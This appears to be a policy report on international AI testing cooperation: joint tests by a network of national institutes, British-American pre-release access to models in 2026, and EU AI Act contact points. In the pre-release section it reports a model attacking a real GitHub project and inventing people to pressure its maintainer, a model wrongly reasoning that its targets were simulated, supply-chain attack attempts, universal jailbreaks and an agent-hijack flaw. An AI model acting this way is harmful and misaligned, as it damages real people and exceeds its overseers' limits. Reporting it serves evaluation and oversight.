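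Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Even their best results for any language, about 57% and 35%, were lower than the weakest category in the earlier chat tests. This suggests that models are less safe when they act than when they talk, but the scoring also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, couldn't work the tools. In English, around 30% of the harmless tasks failed at the execution stage. So a pass rate of 23% does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 77% of cases, and some of its failures would also prevent it from helping a criminal.

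Machine graders were less reliable with agents than with chat. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%, depending on the language. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans.

France and South Korea used the exercise to try out changes. The French team noticed that the machine grader had to judge whether each task was malicious, even though the testers already knew. They wrote a version of the grader's instructions without that step and tried it on another model. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception that it could not explain.

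For the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F. They used Cybench again and Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They first ran both models with identical settings, then changed one thing at a time. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions and doubling the amount of text an agent could produce per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), each made no significant difference. With the higher limit, Model E mostly produced more text and still failed, even though it had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.

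Repeating the tasks mattered more. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. Anyone who tests an agent once and sees it fail could easily conclude that it lacks an ability it has. The institutes found that five attempts removed most of the uncertainty and that increasing the number to ten helped little.

The published accounts contradict each other about the effect of temperature. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, reports that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and Model E hardly changed. Seah and colleagues report the reverse, and their statistical analysis agrees with their separate comparison of scores, so the summary has probably swapped the labels. The error is minor, but outside testers cannot resolve it by rerunning the test because the institutes have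 not disclosed the models' names.

### Members that ran models and members that did not

Members' roles in the joint tests differed greatly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three exercises.

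Kenya's role grew during 2025. In February its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, and by July they were designing tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Four members contributed substantially to the July exercise's design without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that didn't also run models.

Canada is a rich country, yet its position was close to Kenya's, so money doesn't seem to explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues conclude that the division comes from how the Network organises its tests, but they add that they can't tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger part. A small institute may reasonably prefer to supply the language skills that nobody else has and let Singapore pay for the computing.

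The arrangement still has drawbacks. Machine graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this had the least control over the grading instructions. A member that has never run a test under the Network's methods may also struggle to repeat one at home, as grade 4 on the yardstick would require.

### The loss of the word "safety"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed that "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science" would replace "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name. Britain became coordinator for 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which would build public trust in AI and so help people to adopt it. The trade publication MLex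 instead emphasized the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

Good evidence supports the reading that the Network retreated from policy. At the launch, members had three priorities: synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment. They had also agreed on six qualities for risk assessments, including transparency and reproducibility. The Network's main publications of 2026 are all about testing. In the mission statement, members had promised shared approaches to interpreting tests, but the 2026 guidance explicitly leaves interpretation out. Safety institutes would have found it odd in 2024 to be unsure whether a test needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm), but members now list this as an open question.

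The other reading is that the members kept the work they could agree on and gave it an accurate name. There are also good reasons to believe this. The pilot was already about methods, and was described that way in its report, more than a year before the name changed. Good measurement is useful both to governments that worry about catastrophe and to those that mainly want to sell AI abroad. A narrower Network may also have been the only kind the United States would stay in.

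NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) supports this last point. It says that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. The word "safety" does not appear among these aims. Yet the centre hosted the San Diego meeting five months after sitting out the exercise on agents. The United States had stopped joint testing but was still helping to write the common guidance.

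The two readings are compatible. The tests changed little because they were always about measurement, while the members' ambition to act together on the results has faded. It is also worrying that Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test after the one on agents. If the members have replaced joint tests with joint documents, they have given up the activity that uncovered Singapore's scoring error.

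### What the Network advises testers to do

The members published their points of consensus on 13 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Testers should know why they are running a test and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should decide whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use. They should check the quality of the results even when money is short, report each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them, and consider other languages and cultures.

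Few professional testers would disagree with any of this. The five open questions are more interesting because they show where agreement stopped. Besides risk models, members had not settled what to prioritise when resources are limited, which information to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

Britain had promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and it came out in July, when the Network met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a manual for third-party evaluators, the outside testers whom businesses and governments rely on to check a model. It covers computer-graded tests and is written for testers using an existing benchmark.

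Suppose a testing firm wants to measure how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions, and has a benchmark with 200 of them. The staff write down what they want to measure and check by hand that the questions measure it. They then split the questions, using perhaps three for first experiments and about 150 to improve their instructions and settings. They don't look at the remaining 47 until the instructions and settings are final, and they report only the score on those. If they used the same questions both to improve their instructions and to produce the reported score, the score would partly reflect how well the instructions suited those particular questions. The guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

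The staff also start with small runs to catch errors and note which company's servers the model ran on, since a model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's. If a second model does the grading, they compare a sample of its grades with human ones. They read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, such as by looking up the answers online, or knew it was in a test. In the joint tests, a tester who followed these steps would probably have caught the scoring problem in the pilot and the lenient machine graders in the language tests.

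The guidance is therefore useful, but it covers the easier part of the job. It doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things. According to AISI, members plan to turn to agents next. They also haven't settled which steps a tester with little money may skip. In an essay that accompanied the guidance, France's institute proposes starting with cheap tests and going deeper only if the results could change a decision. Singapore's institute wrote another essay, on how to test whole systems. Each essay gives the view of a single institute, and the Network has not adopted either as a common position.

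### Whether anyone has adopted the guidance

It is unclear whether any government, standards body or developer has adopted the consensus points or the guidance. These texts overlap with national rules, but that proves little because much of their content came from the Network's members. The guidance builds on a draft by the American centre and refers repeatedly to British and Singaporean manuals. NIST said the February consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for valid and reproducible tests from developers, and the Network's guidance cites the code, so in this case the EU influenced the Network rather than the reverse.

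It would be better evidence if a member changed its own practice to fit the common method. For instance, the American centre could revise its draft to match something other members had insisted on, or Australia's new institute could write the Network's three-way split of questions into its own testing procedure. The evidence would be stronger still if a government bought tests only from firms that follow the guidance, because the firms would then have a commercial reason to comply.

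Members have adopted some lessons on a smaller scale, from one joint test to the next. After the pilot, they agreed on their cyber instructions in advance. After the language tests, they used two machine graders instead of one, and they kept the machine grades separate from the human graders' worksheets so as not to influence the human graders. In the cyber strand on agents, members ran a version of Cybench that the American centre had written, although the United States wasn't taking part. The institutes clearly learn from one another, but there is no evidence that the lessons carry over to tests that governments or companies rely on.

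### Ideas for a stronger Network

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to analyse and publish its own results. They also call for multi-year funding and dedicated computing power for institutes in Africa. They note that Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

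Separate runs would make joint tests slower and messier. The members found in February 2025 that a single common set-up saved time, and ten institutes running everything separately would produce ten sets of discrepancies to explain. However, the pilot shows that discrepancies can be useful. As a compromise, two or three institutes could repeat a sample of each test, with a different group each time. Access should not be a great obstacle while the Network tests open models, which anyone can download. Access to unreleased models would be much harder to arrange, because every additional institute is another place from which a model or its weaknesses could leak.

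Formal membership tiers would be one way to deal with that risk. Institutes with secure facilities and their own technical staff could exchange sensitive findings, while other members worked on methods and languages. This would only formalize an existing division, since some members already run models and others don't. But it could also make the division permanent, and countries in the lower tier might wonder why they should keep supplying translators. It would be fairer if any member that met published requirements could move up.

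The Network could also have a secretariat, a small permanent staff that organises meetings and follows up on decisions. The cheapest option is for the secretariat to move between countries with the role of coordinator, but each handover would lose contacts and experience, and a year under an uninterested government could be wasted. Housing it permanently in one institute would avoid this but give one government more influence than the others. An existing international organisation such as the OECD could also host it. That would be more neutral and would outlast any one government's interest, but the organisation's officials would probably be further from the technical work and less able to handle secrets. The transfer of the lead role from the United States to Britain most resembles the rotating option, though it is not established whether permanent staff support the role.

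Rules on what to share may matter more than either of these reforms, because the mission statement's "as appropriate" leaves every decision to the member that holds the information. Members could agree, for example, to share code and methods by default, to share results on released models within a month, and to pass on serious weaknesses in unreleased models only to institutes that can protect them. But the British and American institutes see unreleased models under agreements with the companies, so they may not be free to pass on what they find. Companies might also grant less access if they expected nine other governments to read the results.

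The members have taken up little of this so far. In February 2026 they listed sharing as an open question, and in July Canada's institute gave its own answer in an essay that favours openness, with exceptions for dangerous details. The essay is mostly about what testers should publish. It is arguably more urgent to settle the separate problem of what governments should tell one another in confidence.

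### The break-ins of July 2026 and the Network's grade

The AI agent break-ins of July 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, were a natural occasion for the members to act together, but it is not established whether they did. AISI's account of that month's meeting in Seoul does not mention the break-ins, though the meeting may have come too early for that. The mission statement gives the Network no task in an emergency, so it would have had to improvise one. Its expertise was relevant, because the incidents happened while companies were testing their models. The July guidance tells testers to isolate the test environment and to cut off internet access where the test doesn't need it, but mainly to stop models from cheating, and it refers anyone who tests agents to other manuals.

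The Network barely reaches grade 3 on the yardstick. It easily meets grades 1 and 2, since every member has named an institute or office and the teams in the pilot met weekly. It reaches grade 3 because three institutes exchanged code and logs in the pilot and Britain ran an internal French benchmark. Governments did share material, but it was low-risk and mostly about models that anyone could already download. There is no public sign that a member has used the Network to warn the others about a weakness in an unreleased model, although such a warning would probably be confidential.

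The Network would reach grade 4 if one national testing procedure demonstrably followed the July guidance. Grade 5 is much further off. For a joint test to change a developer's decision, the members would have to test a model the developer had not yet released, or at least tell the developer what they found and check whether it fixed the problem.

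## Britain and the United States: permission to test models before release

The Network's joint tests mostly used open models. Since 2024, the British and American institutes have also tested unreleased models together, with the developers' consent. In September 2026 it became clear that the British institute also needed the US government's consent.

### The agreements of 2024

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The two governments planned to align their testing methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges. Neither government could enforce the memorandum, and it gave neither country's institute a right of access to any company's model.

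In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to give the companies feedback together with its British partner, which has separate, voluntary agreements with the main developers. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

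Outsiders have trouble checking how well the British agreements work. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

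### What the testers do and what the developer gets back

When it tests for dangerous abilities, the institute often uses a version of the model without some of its usual safeguards, so that staff can see what the model is able to do even where it would normally refuse. In one cyber test, Zero Energy, the model attacks the simulated network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test the first time the institute used it, in just over five hours and without human help.

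The simulated company had no staff defending it, so the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-guarded business. The institute still thinks the model can probably do more than the testers observed, because the model did original security research of a kind they had not seen before.

Other testers attack the safeguards themselves, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that finding one took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, although the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The developers' safeguards clearly improved, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

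The developer learns which weaknesses the testers found and, ideally, gets enough detail to reproduce them. An accident in July 2026 shows why the detail matters. During a British test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get protected information out of a simulated network. It then submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing website GitHub and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and Anthropic later restarted the test many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

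The institute's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, without good grounds, that the targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 by the time of the accident, but a developer could also use findings like these to repair a model before release.

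The best-documented case of a developer making changes after this kind of testing is OpenAI, which described its work with both institutes in September 2025. The American testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. By combining these flaws with another trick, an attacker could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them.

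This reaches grade 5 on the yardstick because a developer fixed a fault that government testers had found. However, this account comes from the company itself, and the changes were repairs to safeguards. There appears to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a British test.

### How the test of Claude Mythos Preview influenced ministers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that it was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company.

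On 15 April, UK ministers told British business leaders in an open letter that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They also passed on the institute's estimate that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. About a week after the model's announcement, the institute had therefore changed what the government told businesses, without having any legal power over Anthropic. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses on how to defend themselves.

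The institute was influential because it had early access and staff who could interpret what they saw. Few governments had either, so the others had good reason to ask the British institute what it had learnt. But it mainly influenced people who had to defend themselves against Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model to trusted organisations because it was so good at exploiting security flaws, and there is no public sign that the British test led to that decision.

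### The suspension of foreign access in June 2026

In June the US government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords complaining that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. In the same debate, on 16 June, a minister said the British institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

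By 30 June the US government had lifted the restrictions, but on different terms for each model. Kumari reports that it cleared Fable 5 for wider release but restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations. Yet the British institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked the GitHub project. The institute must have kept its access or regained it quickly, which suggests that testers' access was more secure than that of ordinary foreign customers.

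Governments without such an arrangement were in a weaker position. South Korea, for example, could not have continued any cyber defence work that depended on either model while the controls applied. An ally could switch to another model, but it would have to repeat much of its testing first. In cyber defence, suddenly losing access to a model may be worse than never having had it, because the defenders will have organised their work around it.

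### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal in October

The dispute became public in stages, and the exact date of the American request is unknown.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September, but only for approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The British institute did not get the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. At about the same time, the institute was testing OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

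The Financial Times reported the missing Anthropic test about a week later, and British officials told the paper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, was calmer when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. He said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

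On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York that day, during a trip in which he promoted the UK AI Security Institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. On 25 September, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

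On 28 September the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The publication date is weak evidence that the institute still had access despite the request, because it had tested Astra weeks earlier. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discussed the findings on 8 September.

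The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Release | Did the British institute have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | No |
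| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model the institute is known to have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked Politico's report to the three models of 22 September, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed the link. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access either.

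It isn't certain that the American request caused the institute to lose access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Since June the older Mythos 5 had been cleared only for approved American organisations, so Anthropic may have released its successor on the same terms. Anthropic was also working with the US government on expanding access to partners abroad.

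The institute's testing was also limited that month. It had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the GitHub accident and could resume most of its work only around 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1 on launch day, some of the most interesting tests would have had to wait.

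### Whether Washington asked for a delay or a ban

Accounts differ on how strict the request was. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the companies were to hold new models until an American review. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* similarly describes a request not to share models "without prior review by US authorities". But Rozen, a Reuters reporter, summarising the Telegraph's article in October, described a request not to share models with the institute at all before release, and LBC called it a ban.

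The request was probably to wait, as the earliest reports agree. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. This is a reasonable concern if a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, because the government needs time to repair them. A rule that Americans go first would also explain how the institute could test Astra before its release, if the American review finished early enough.

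For the British testers, however, a delay could easily have the same effect as a ban. Suppose a developer finishes a model three weeks before its launch, the American review takes two weeks, and the British tests take another two. The British results would arrive a week after the launch. The institute could still warn businesses, but the developer could no longer fix any faults before release. Unless developers were willing to postpone launches, whether the British institute could finish in time would depend on how quickly American officials worked.

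### Would a British statute have helped?

British law did not oblige Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing and set conditions for release. It said the AI Security Institute had world-class technical skills but was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

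Parliament could most easily regulate American companies through their British sales, by forbidding them to offer an advanced model in Britain until the institute had tested it. This might well work for a model like Opus 5.5, because Anthropic wants British customers. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

The effect of a British statute would also depend on whether Washington makes a request or issues an order. In September the White House made a request, and a company with a legal duty in Britain could have cited that duty to ask for an exception. In June the US government imposed export controls, which Anthropic had to obey. If a British statute had required Anthropic to provide the same model, the company would have had to break American law or withdraw the model from Britain, and it would almost certainly have withdrawn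 it. A statute would have more force over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American.

Legal powers could also reduce the access that companies now give voluntarily. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. A company that shares a model only because the law requires it is likely to share little more than the law specifies. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the voluntary agreements and allowing compulsion only when a company refuses.

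A statute would probably not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. The better argument for one is domestic, since it could require a regulator to respond when the institute finds a serious danger and settle how the institute answers to Parliament. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

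### How much the quick reversal proves

The interruption supports the pessimistic conclusion that technical coordination lasts only while the developers' home government allows it. The British institute had a large budget, respected staff and years of cooperation with both companies, but the White House still asked the companies to hold models back. The 2024 memorandum offered Britain no remedy, and it plays no part in the published accounts of how access returned.

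A more hopeful conclusion is that Washington values the tie enough to restore it. Only 17 days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Soon afterwards, the institute had access to Gemini 4 Argon. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute shared its findings on that model with the prime minister before he gave a speech on keeping AI under human control. It is unclear whether Anthropic has also given the institute Mythos 5.1.

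The way Britain won the reversal makes it less reassuring, however. Narayan lobbied for it and said a summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Most countries can't arrange a summit like that. The access would probably be safer if the White House had changed its mind because it needed the British test results. That may be what happened, since the American centre has a much smaller budget and could use the help, but no official has given that as the reason. The companies can now share models with the British institute without displeasing the administration, but they are still free to refuse.

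The pessimistic conclusion is therefore closer to the truth, though it applies more to access than to technical work as a whole. Nothing public suggests that the two institutes stopped exchanging methods during the dispute. Narayan himself said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A written American commitment to a fixed review period, or continued British access to a model under export controls, would be better evidence of a durable tie.

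### The agreement between Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia signed their memorandum on joint research and staff exchanges in May 2026. Neither country is home to OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither government can grant or withdraw the other's access to the companies' unreleased models. Australia's agreements with leading companies depend on American permission, as Britain's do.

The two institutes can still train each other's staff, design tests and study open models without that permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Britain and Australia could therefore work together on open models to study abilities close to those of the most advanced models, several months late. That would be too slow for a warning like the one ministers sent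 to businesses about Mythos Preview, but Washington could not easily interrupt the work.

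## The European Union: contact points required by law

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to name an office that the others can reach, and it gives the European Commission's AI Office legal power over developers. Neither the Network nor the British institute can require anyone to cooperate, so the Act is a good test of whether a legal duty produces working contacts faster than a summit statement does.

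### What each member state must name

Article 70 of the Act requires two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and can demand corrections or impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify some high-risk products. A state may give both jobs to one office or divide them among many. It must choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact, tell the Commission which one, and publish electronic contact details. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

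The European Commission's *Article 70* also requires enough permanently available staff who understand AI, cyber security, data protection and fundamental rights. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have adequate money and people. But the article sets no minimum number of staff, no time limit for answering a message and no communication checks. A state can therefore name an office, publish its address and meet most of these requirements before the office has answered any message from abroad.

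The contact point mainly passes on information. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German one collects and shares the contact details of the country's other AI authorities. It also processes information from the AI Office and other states, and files any required reports that the other authorities don't send themselves. This helps, for example, a Portuguese official who doesn't know which German regulator supervises a particular product, but it helps less if she needs somebody who can assess a danger the same night.

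### How many states met the deadline

*Portugal is not alone* (ECO News, 2025) reports that seven of the 27 member states were on the Commission's official list a month after the deadline. This is the best available count of states that met the deadline, but it is rough. Spain was listed because it had already created an AI supervision agency, but its formal designation was still pending in April 2026.

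The list barely grew over the following months. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) counted eight contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still had eight in mid-April, with three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) marked as awaiting final adoption. The rows for the other 19 member states were blank.

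By November 2026 more governments had acted. *Ευρώπη* (2026) ("Europe"), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cites Politico figures that the Commission had confirmed. Six states (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had named no supervisory authority, and ten had made only a provisional decision. That leaves 11 with a final decision, so 21 of the 27 had chosen an authority at least provisionally.

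Italy's law took effect about two months after the deadline and Finland's five months after it, but most states took longer. Only 11 of the 27 had finished by 9 November 2026, so the median delay, that of the 14th state, was more than 15 months and still growing.

These counts depend on what qualifies as naming an office. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, classed Hungary as one of nine states that had clearly designated their authorities, because a government decree had made a minister the contact point. Five months later, the Commission counted Hungary among the states with no authority.

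### What the Commission did about late states

The Commission warned on its website that it could open an infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice, against any state that missed the deadline. There is no public sign that it had done so by November 2026. That month Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked it to start formal proceedings, which suggests that none were under way.

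Others had pressed for action much earlier. In September 2025, 31 civil society organisations signed the *Open Letter* (2025) from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The letter accused the Commission of encouraging governments as they missed their deadlines.

The Commission has been stricter about other laws. It sent letters of formal notice to 18 states that had not named authorities under the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing, or had not shown that these authorities had the necessary powers, according to SAPO's *Comissão Europeia alerta para falhas na lei sobre governação de dados*. Such a letter opens an infringement procedure and gives a government two months to reply. In September 2026 the Commission sent letters over several other missed deadlines, including letters to every member state about industrial pollution. The AI Act is not among the cases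 listed in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*.

The Commission may have held back because the EU was rewriting the Act, and it would have been awkward to take a government to court for not preparing for duties the EU was about to postpone.

### Germany, Denmark and Estonia

Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, as its contact point but was slow to pass the necessary law. The responsible ministry's draft was dated 11 September 2025, nearly six weeks after the deadline, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The cabinet adopted a draft on 10 February 2026, and in mid-June both chambers of parliament still had to approve it. The draft would make the Bundesnetzagentur the main market surveillance authority and leave specialised regulators in charge of their own fields. It is unclear whether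 parliament has since passed the law or how many people staff the contact point.

The office described itself as the contact point before the law was in place. An early version of its page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single point of contact (Single Point of Contact)*, listed its tasks with the proviso that the government or legislature might decide otherwise. The current page lists them without that proviso. Without a statute, an office can pass on messages but would probably struggle to order a company to withdraw a product.

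Denmark's law came into force on the day of the deadline and made the Danish Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point. The Danish data protection authority and the courts' administration also supervise AI. Denmark's example shows that a small state willing to centralise could meet the deadline. Yet the Danish row on the Commission's list was still blank in April 2026, so a foreign official relying on it would not have found the agency.

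Estonia has one of Europe's most digital governments, but in June 2026 it had no AI supervisory authority. The Commission criticised the delay and urged Estonia to develop a supervision framework quickly, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*, although it is unclear whether this was a formal step. The minister responsible, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU's changes to its AI laws. She said the decisions could come early in the next parliament's term, and that she would prefer a central EU supervisor. Estonia was not among the six states without an authority in November, so it had presumably made at least a provisional choice by then.

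Pakosta's preference is reasonable for a country of Estonia's size, because experts who can examine an AI system are scarce and 27 small teams would compete for them. But if several governments are waiting for Brussels to take over the job, the delay partly reflects a disagreement about whether national authorities should do it at all.

### How a warning travels

The Act has one reporting route for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful models. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, assess borrowers or run critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the company that supplies such a system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened.

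Suppose a Spanish company sells software that ranks emergency calls, and a man in Lithuania dies after the software rates his call as minor. The company must report to the Lithuanian authority as soon as it suspects a link, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. The first report can be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as ordering the call centre to stop using the software. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts.

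A call centre in Latvia that uses the same software needs the warning just as much. The Lithuanian authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about any measure it adopts and the results of its risk evaluation. It can use the EU's existing alert system for dangerous products. The contact points help authorities find each other, but the alert doesn't have to go through them.

The other route is for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) that are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Their developers report serious incidents directly to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act requires only that they report "without undue delay", but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines.

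| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most powerful models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days | 15 days |

All these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its product's role in it. OpenAI identified the breach of the Australian health portal about two months after it happened, so a deadline of this kind would have started only then. Even two days is a long time if an AI agent is still moving through other people's computers. The limits are better suited to a regulator's investigation of a faulty product than to an emergency.

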